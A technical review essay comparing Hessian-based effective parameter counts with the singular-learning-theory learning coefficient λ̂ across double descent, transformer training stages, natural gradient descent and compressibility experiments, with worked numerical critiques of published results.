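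Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the smaller eigenvalues biases the count, but expect the effect to be negligible. However, in a network with ten million parameters, the omitted directions would together add 1,000 to the count if their curvature averaged one ten-thousandth of z, while 100 eigenvalues can add at most 100. The ResNet counts are therefore better understood as measuring how large the leading eigenvalues are relative to z.

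Computing the remaining eigenvalues is difficult. The 2026 study of near-zero eigenvalues used a network with 410,880 parameters, far smaller than a standard ResNet18, but computed only the largest 5,000 eigenvalues because the full matrix would take more than a terabyte of memory. Maddox and colleagues did compute complete spectra for networks of up to 6,000 parameters, trained to separate two interlocking spirals. As they added layers, the test loss showed double descent and the count followed it. As they added width, neither peaked. These results show that the pattern does not depend on truncation in small networks, but small networks have far fewer shallow directions to leave out.

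### Comparing networks of different sizes

Rescaling the weights can change the count, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterization. Wilson, a coauthor, concedes the problem again in his 2025 paper but argues that flatness is still informative because flatter solutions are easier to compress.

The restriction is clear for two networks of the same shape, but double descent involves networks of different widths, and a fixed cut-off z need not have the same meaning at every width. In the sum model with d weights, the one nonzero eigenvalue is d. Dividing the prediction by √d, a common way to keep the outputs of wide layers at a steady size, makes that eigenvalue 1 for every d. At z = 10, going from 10 weights to 1,000 raises the count from 0.50 to 0.99 without this scaling and leaves it at 0.09 with it, although both versions of the model can produce the same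 functions.

ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the overall size of the preceding weights doesn't affect the function. But doubling those weights divides the curvature along them by four. If wider networks end training with larger or smaller weights than narrower ones, the count will change for that reason too.

The loss function also affects the count. For a two-class classifier, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. A network with p = 0.91 on every example has a training loss of 0.094, and one with p = 0.999 has a loss of 0.001, so both would pass the test of having a loss below 0.1. The curvature is 82 times smaller for the second network. If the outputs respond equally to the weights in both networks, every eigenvalue is smaller by the same factor.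 Dividing the earlier spectrum of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by 82 lowers its count at z = 0.002 from 4.14 to 2.29.

A wider network that fits the training data more tightly could therefore have a lower count simply because it is more confident. Comparing networks at exactly the same training loss would reduce this problem, and so would using squared error. *TPV* (2025) notes that the Hessian for squared error approaches the Gauss–Newton matrix as the training errors shrink. That matrix does not vanish when the fit is perfect.

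### Linear regression and a count based on predictions

Maddox and colleagues also report that the count explains double descent in a linear model, where exact calculation is possible. They drew 200 targets from a normal distribution and created 20 informative features, each equal to the target plus noise. They then added increasing numbers of pure-noise features. The test error peaked near 200 features and then fell, and they report that the count rose and fell with it. Wilson repeats the result and attributes it to the extra features spreading the signal over more parameters, so that the data determine each parameter less strongly.

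Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar dispute this in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. Linear regression without weight decay corresponds to z = 0, where the count equals the Hessian rank. The rank rises with the number of features until it reaches the number of examples, then stays there, so it cannot explain a second fall in test error.

A positive cut-off makes the problem worse. Let X be the table of features, with one row per example. The Hessian XᵀX/n has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀ/n, whose size depends only on the number of examples. Each new feature adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to XXᵀ/n, so none of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n can fall. At a fixed z, adding features therefore never lowers the count.

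The table shows the size of the effect for 200 examples and independent Gaussian features of variance one. The last column is the alternative count that Curth and colleagues propose.

| Features | Hessian rank | Count at z = 0.1 | Rank minus count | Count on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 85 | 15 | 202 |
| 190 | 190 | 142 | 48 | 4,222 |
| 210 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4,444 |
| 400 | 200 | 183 | 17 | 201 |
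| 2,000 | 200 | 198 | 2 | 22 |

The rise and fall that Maddox and colleagues report resembles the fourth column, not the third. They prove in an appendix that the rank of the Hessian minus its count equals the count for the inverse Hessian with cut-off 1/z. Their linear result would make sense if it described this inverse, but it cannot describe the Hessian itself unless the cut-off or the scale of the features also changed.

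The fourth column counts directions with small but nonzero curvature, which cause the peak. When the label noise has variance one, it moves the fitted weights along direction i by an amount with variance 1/(n·h_i). Near the threshold, some eigenvalues are close to zero, so the weights move far and predictions on new inputs become erratic. Adding features raises those eigenvalues and makes the fit more stable. In this model, the second descent therefore comes with steeper curvature, contrary to the explanation based on flatness.

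Curth and colleagues count effective parameters through the predictions instead. In linear regression, and in several other methods, a prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + s_n(x)y_n

Their count is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + s_n(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. If a model averages the k nearest training examples, its squared weights sum to 1/k, so its count is n/k. For ordinary regression with fewer features than examples, the count on the training inputs equals the number of features. Once the model fits every training label exactly, the count on the training inputs stays at n, because the prediction for each training example copies that example's label. The count on new inputs can still fall, as the table shows.

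Curth and colleagues applied this count to decision trees, boosting and regression on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, following the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. In each case, the original plots had switched from one way of adding parameters to another. For trees, the first part of the curve shows the error as a single tree gains leaves, and the second part shows it as more trees are averaged. The error has at most one dip when parameters are added in only one of these ways, and the peak moves when the switch comes earlier or later. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against the count computed on new inputs, the curves folded back into the classical U shape.

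This is strong evidence that a useful count must depend on where the model makes predictions. In a linear model, MacKay's count reflects prediction uncertainty only at the training inputs. However, the alternative requires predictions that are explicit weighted sums of the labels, and a neural network's predictions generally are not. Curth and colleagues leave deep double descent as an open question. Their objection refutes the claim for linear models but not for deep networks, because a network's Hessian depends on the weights that training finds, and its eigenvalues can fall as width increases.

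### Double descent after averaging

Recent work gives reasons to put less weight on double descent as a test of complexity measures. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Early stopping can also remove it. A measure that tracks the double descent peak in test error may therefore be uninformative about networks trained in the usual way.

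In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) find that the double descent peak in test loss depends on using a single set of weights. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels random. At each width, they trained eight networks by stochastic gradient descent and compared them with the averaged predictions of eight SGLD chains, which approximate a Bayesian posterior. The individual networks had the usual peak, but the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

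They then made all the labels random, so the best possible prediction gives every class a probability of one tenth and has a loss of log 10, or 2.303. At the peak, the individual networks had an average loss of 8.659, but the loss of the averaged predictions stayed at 2.303. Longer chains and smaller steps changed the loss of the averaged predictions by at most 0.019 at the widths they checked. Averaging may not be the only cause of the difference, since gradient descent fitted the random labels almost perfectly and posterior samples need not.

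Ordinary ensembles had a smaller effect. Averaging at least 32 networks trained by gradient descent removed the rise in test error between two widths near the threshold when 20% of the labels were random. When all labels were random, averaging 16 networks did not remove the rise in test loss.

The Bayesian theory behind both MacKay's evidence and the λ/n learning curve describes averaged predictions, and in these results those predictions had almost no peak. Cheng and Spiegel also note that nobody has shown that singular learning theory explains double descent in full generality. MacKay's count at a trained solution might still predict how much worse a single network does than the averaged prediction. Testing this would require computing the count for each network, at a stated cut-off and equal training loss, and comparing it with the gap between that network's loss and the loss of the averaged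 prediction.

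## Networks measured with both the learning coefficient and the Hessian

Researchers have estimated learning coefficients for networks ranging from toy models to language models with billions of parameters. When they have also reported a Hessian quantity, it has usually been the trace, which measures total curvature, not the effective number of parameters.

### Known values and ResNet18

The LLC estimate λ̂ is best supported in deep linear networks, where Lau and colleagues compared it with exact values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They tested it at solutions they had constructed and at solutions found by stochastic gradient descent. The estimates stayed accurate in the second test, even though using the same data for training and estimation might have biased them.

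A Hessian count with a low cut-off would have passed nearly the same test. If the correct matrix has the highest rank that the narrowest layer allows, the Hessian rank equals 2λ at every solution. If its rank is lower, the Hessian rank can still be close to 2λ. For example, when two 10-by-10 weight matrices have a correct product of rank 5, the exact formula gives 2λ = 94, and the Hessian rank is 100 at any solution where one of the matrices is invertible. A 6% gap is hard to see across networks that differ in size by a factor of 100,000. The tests show that the sampler works on large networks when the curvatures are large enough, but not that it detects anything a Hessian count would miss.

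Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time for ResNet18, whose true λ is unknown. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished those runs from one another. Stronger weight decay also lowered λ̂.

Curvature alone might explain the effect of the learning rate. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable along any direction with curvature above 2/η, so raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 200 to 20 and rules out the sharpest minima. Lau and colleagues did not compute a Hessian count for these networks, so we don't know whether it would have ranked them the same way as the learning coefficient.

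### Stage boundaries in a small transformer

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked λ̂ through the training of two small transformers. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict text. The other, with about 50,000, learned to do linear regression from context. Each of its input sequences contained examples from a new random linear function, and it had to predict the next output.

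The researchers smoothed the λ̂ curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. In the text model, the stages matched recognisable changes. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly matched such stages to known events after training, and have not yet predicted a transition in advance.

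The Hessian comparison covers only the regression transformer. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues throughout training, using a batch of 1,024 examples. The λ̂ curve has stage boundaries at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps.

| Training steps | λ̂ | Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 20,000 | Rising | Rising |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | Rising | Falling |
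| 40,000 to 120,000 | Falling | Falling |
| 120,000 to 320,000 | Falling overall | Turn upwards at the start |

Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian statistics miss three of the four stage boundaries. The boundary the statistics do match is presumably the one at 126,000 steps, close to where the curvature starts to rise. The curvature's earlier peak, at 20,000 steps, is in the middle of a stage.

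This comparison favours λ̂ because λ̂ defines the boundaries and so cannot miss any. The first two boundaries are also clear from the test loss alone. Some independent evidence suggests that the boundaries mark real changes in the network. For example, after 40,000 steps the network got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones.

A more basic problem is that neither Hessian statistic is an effective parameter count. The trace adds up the curvatures, so one direction with curvature 100 contributes as much as a thousand with curvature 0.1. In a quadratic basin, each direction adds at most one half to λ̂, however steep it is. Suppose a network has one direction with curvature 100 and a hundred with curvature 0.1. If the large curvature falls to 50 and the small ones rise to 0.2, the trace falls from 110 to 70, but λ̂ rises from 5.0 to 8.8 at a cut-off of 1, the value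 implied by the settings for this transformer.

A purely quadratic loss could therefore produce the disagreement between 20,000 and 40,000 steps. It could also produce the later one, if the network came to rely on fewer but steeper directions. Consistent with this, Hoogland and colleagues found that in the third and fourth stages many of the weights that rescale signals before the output went to zero, and the network came to compute its prediction from a handful of dimensions. They suggest that these changes explain part of the fall in λ̂. The experiment shows that λ̂ is not a measure of total curvature, but it does not test whether λ̂ differs from MacKay's count.

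### Natural gradient descent

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) also compares λ̂ with the Hessian trace. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens steps along shallow directions and shortens them along steep ones. Saghir and colleagues expected this to move the weights away from highly degenerate regions, where many Fisher eigenvalues are close to zero.

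They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Both λ̂ and the Hessian trace were higher after natural gradient descent than after ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In practice, natural gradient descent requires adding a multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, and a large multiple turns the method back into ordinary gradient descent. Reducing the multiple raised λ̂, as they had predicted.

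In another experiment, they trained a network by ordinary gradient descent until λ̂ stabilised, then continued from the same weights separately with natural and ordinary gradient descent. λ̂ often rose under natural gradient descent, while under ordinary gradient descent it stayed level or rose more slowly. Larger steps alone do not seem to explain the rise, because when they raised the ordinary learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss dropped sharply but λ̂ did not increase.

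The estimate λ̂ levelled off under both methods, but the Hessian trace kept falling. Saghir and colleagues treat both as measures of effective dimension, but a trace can fall without any direction becoming irrelevant. For the example spectrum of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, halving every curvature halves the trace from 11.1 to 5.6 but lowers λ̂ only from 2.07 to 1.94 at a cut-off of 0.002. Curvatures often shrink together late in training because cross-entropy loss becomes flatter as a classifier grows more confident. MacKay's count would also have nearly levelled off under these conditions, so the result does not favour 2λ over it.

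### Cut-offs in published experiments

The Hessian count to compare with λ̂ depends on the estimator's settings, because the matching cut-off in a quadratic basin is g/(nβ). For their two-layer text model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size. With m = 100 and g = 100, nβ is 21.7 and the cut-off is 4.6.

That figure holds if the pull enters the sampling density as (g/2)|w − w*|², as in the paper's main text. However, an appendix table lists 200 instead of 100 for this model, and the printed update rule contains an extra factor of one half. The cut-off could be from 2.3 to 9.2, depending on which value and update rule were used in the experiment.

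The table also includes two later studies. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates λ for language models, and *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) estimates it for a network that solves the heat equation. The last column shows the fraction of a parameter that a direction with curvature 0.1 would count as.

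| Network | nβ | g | Cut-off | Weight of curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, text | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 2% |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 1 | 9% |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia | 30 | 300 | 10 | 1% |
| Barajas-Solano, heat equation | 46 | 1 | 0.022 | 82% |

The same cut-off can have different effects in different networks, because curvature depends on the scale of the weights and the loss. But trained networks usually have a few steep directions and many shallow ones. At a cut-off between 1 and 10, most directions would contribute roughly in proportion to their curvature, so λ̂ would behave like the Hessian's trace with the contributions of the steepest directions capped.

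Other settings are even further apart. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses g = 10,000 and β = 1, which gives a cut-off of 10,000/n. Repeated estimates varied by less than 5%, so the procedure is repeatable, but every run could share the same bias.

### Separating curvature from higher-order terms

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* provides the most direct measurement of how much of λ̂ is a Hessian count. It covers the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training, on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. The researchers perturbed the weights of each of 144 components separately, where a component is either an attention head or a block of ordinary hidden units. They used the change in the model's predictions as the loss, which makes each checkpoint an exact minimum,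 so leftover training gradients cannot distort the result.

For each set of perturbed weights, they compared the actual loss with its quadratic approximation. The quadratic part gives half of MacKay's count, computed from the Fisher matrix, and the main correction is quartic. They considered only perturbations that barely affect the predictions, and measured each weight in units of the typical size of the weights in its matrix. At a cut-off of 0.0001 in these units, the quartic part was typically 0.03% of the quadratic part, so λ̂ is almost entirely a Hessian count in this region.

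Higher-order terms shrink faster than quadratic ones near a minimum, so the restriction to small perturbations makes this result more likely. The result therefore does not show that 2λ equals the Hessian rank in the limit. The effective parameter count also showed no sign of settling at a value that could be taken as the rank. Between cut-offs of 0.0001 and 0.000001, it rose about fourfold for each tenfold reduction in the cut-off. At cut-offs above about 0.1, it was proportional to the trace.

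To see how much each component of the model mattered, the researchers set its output to zero and measured how far the predictions changed. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in this effect, although much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. For changes in the count, the correlation was 0.47 among the 118 components outside the bracket-matching circuit, but only 0.09 among the 26 components in it.

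Their explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by steepening directions that the data already constrain. This increases the trace but not a count of constrained directions, which already includes them. Both 2λ and MacKay's count have this limitation. The trace, which measures total curvature, can therefore be better for tracking a component's growing importance.

The estimates from ordinary SGLD sampling, which carried the weights far from the trained model, reflected more than curvature. Their correlation with the size of the quartic term was 0.50 after controlling for the trace, and they had almost no correlation with the trace itself. But a typical component's effect on the predictions tended to be slightly smaller at checkpoints where its quartic term was larger. The estimates did track one development that no local measure captured, the change in how accurately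 the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket could be read from the model's internal activity.

### A test that could tell the counts apart

A decisive test should start with a network where the two counts are known to differ, such as the linear network with two 10-by-10 weight matrices and a correct output of zero. If the estimator detects higher-order terms, λ̂ at zero weights should approach 37.5 as nβ increases, while MacKay's count stays at 0.

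The next step would be to compare λ̂ with half of MacKay's count, at the same cut-off, in a trained network small enough to compute its full Hessian spectrum. Raising nβ lowers the cut-off. A quadratic or exactly flat direction adds the same amount to both quantities, but a quartic direction adds about one quarter to λ̂ and nothing to MacKay's count. A gap that remained at low cut-offs would therefore be evidence of higher-order terms. The chains would also have to be long enough because, as Cai stresses, the estimate from a short chain, the estimate from a long chain at a fixed temperature and the theoretical λ can all differ.

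Barajas-Solano's heat-equation network would be a good candidate for measuring both quantities. He reports 20,601 parameters, which matches three hidden layers of 100 units, but he describes two layers of 50, which would give 2,751. Either size is small enough to compute the full Hessian. Using a sampler with full gradients, he found λ̂ ≈ 9.5, equivalent to about 19 parameters, for every batch size, learning rate and random seed he tried.

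He also varied the assumed noise level, which is equivalent to varying the temperature. Reducing the noise standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the loss by 100, which has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 0.022 to 0.00022. λ̂ rose only slightly. In a quadratic basin, this would mean that few eigenvalues lie between those two values, so a Hessian count, which he did not compute, should also be close to 19. Even an accurate count would not determine how a solution extrapolates, since two of his solutions with the same λ̂ and similar losses made noticeably different predictions beyond the time period used in training.

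Directions with higher-order terms are also the hardest to sample. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) examines a small network after grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after the network has fitted its training data. The estimate λ̂ was 116.7 for the whole network and 147 for one of its blocks. In a quadratic basin with the same settings, a block cannot have a higher count than the whole network, so the discrepancy must come from the settings, the sampling or the shape of the loss. For a single inactive unit, where higher-order terms could matter most, the estimate was negative and no setting fixed it.

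*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) compares λ̂ with measures based on the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix related to the Fisher matrix. These spectral measures clearly separated networks before and after grokking in two tasks (p < 0.001). λ̂ separated them clearly in one task but only marginally in the other (p ≈ 0.05). Each λ̂ estimate required 4,400 forward and backward passes, and using about nine times as many did not change the ratios between the values before and after grokking. The result shows that curvature can detect this kind of change at least as reliably as λ̂, although the smallest eigenvalues are not a parameter count.

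### Compressibility as an outside yardstick

Compression offers a check that uses neither sampling nor the Hessian. If a network uses few effective parameters, it should be possible to store its weights less precisely without losing much accuracy. Urdshals and colleagues connect this idea to λ through the minimum description length principle, which treats the best model as the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. They prove that a suitable code needs about λ log n more than the ideal code length when the model can represent the truth. They then argue, less formally, that storing each of d weights so that the loss rises by at most ε requires about

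(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight

The connection was tested on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. The main method was quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 increased almost linearly with λ̂, with R² of at least 0.98.

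They also tried three other methods:

- **Factorization:** replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher λ̂ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model.
- **Adding random noise:** models with higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. With equal noise on every weight, the pattern was more complicated.
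- **Pruning attention heads:** the results were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

The high R² values are weaker evidence than they look, because any quantity that rises steadily during training could fit well. Both λ̂ and the number of values needed rose smoothly during training for most of the models. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values needed against training step gives a similar curve. A better test would compare different networks at the same training loss.

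The formula also cannot explain the size of the effect. With ε = 0.5, it gives λ/d bits per weight, so a λ of 500 in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, would mean about 0.00004 bits per weight. The formula describes the limit of small ε and leaves out constants, and those constants must account for nearly all of the bits here.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates, which are in the hundreds, are unrealistic for such large networks. λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, and they used nβ = 30, so a value of 100 means that the sampled weights had a loss 3.3 higher on average than the trained model's. A rise of that size divides the typical probability of the correct token by 28. The samples were therefore well outside the region covered by the compression tests, where the loss rose by at most 0.5.

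This could even create the correlation. Suppose the samples are so far from the trained weights that their loss is 10.8, the same as guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. A checkpoint with a loss of 3.5 would then have λ̂ ≈ 220, and a later one with a loss of 2.5 would have λ̂ ≈ 250. λ̂ would rise during training only because the checkpoint's loss fell. Reporting the samples' average loss beside each estimate would show whether this happened.

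Urdshals and colleagues did not test a Hessian count, though they describe the theoretical basis for using one as weak. For quantization, the trace of the Hessian H is a more natural comparison than a count. Rounding to values spaced Δ apart adds an error with variance of about Δ²/12 to each weight. In a quadratic basin, this raises the loss by about Δ² × trace(H)/24. For a given increase in loss, the number of values needed should therefore grow with the range of the weights times the square root of the trace. Computing this product for the same checkpoints would show whether λ̂ predicts compressibility any better than curvature does.
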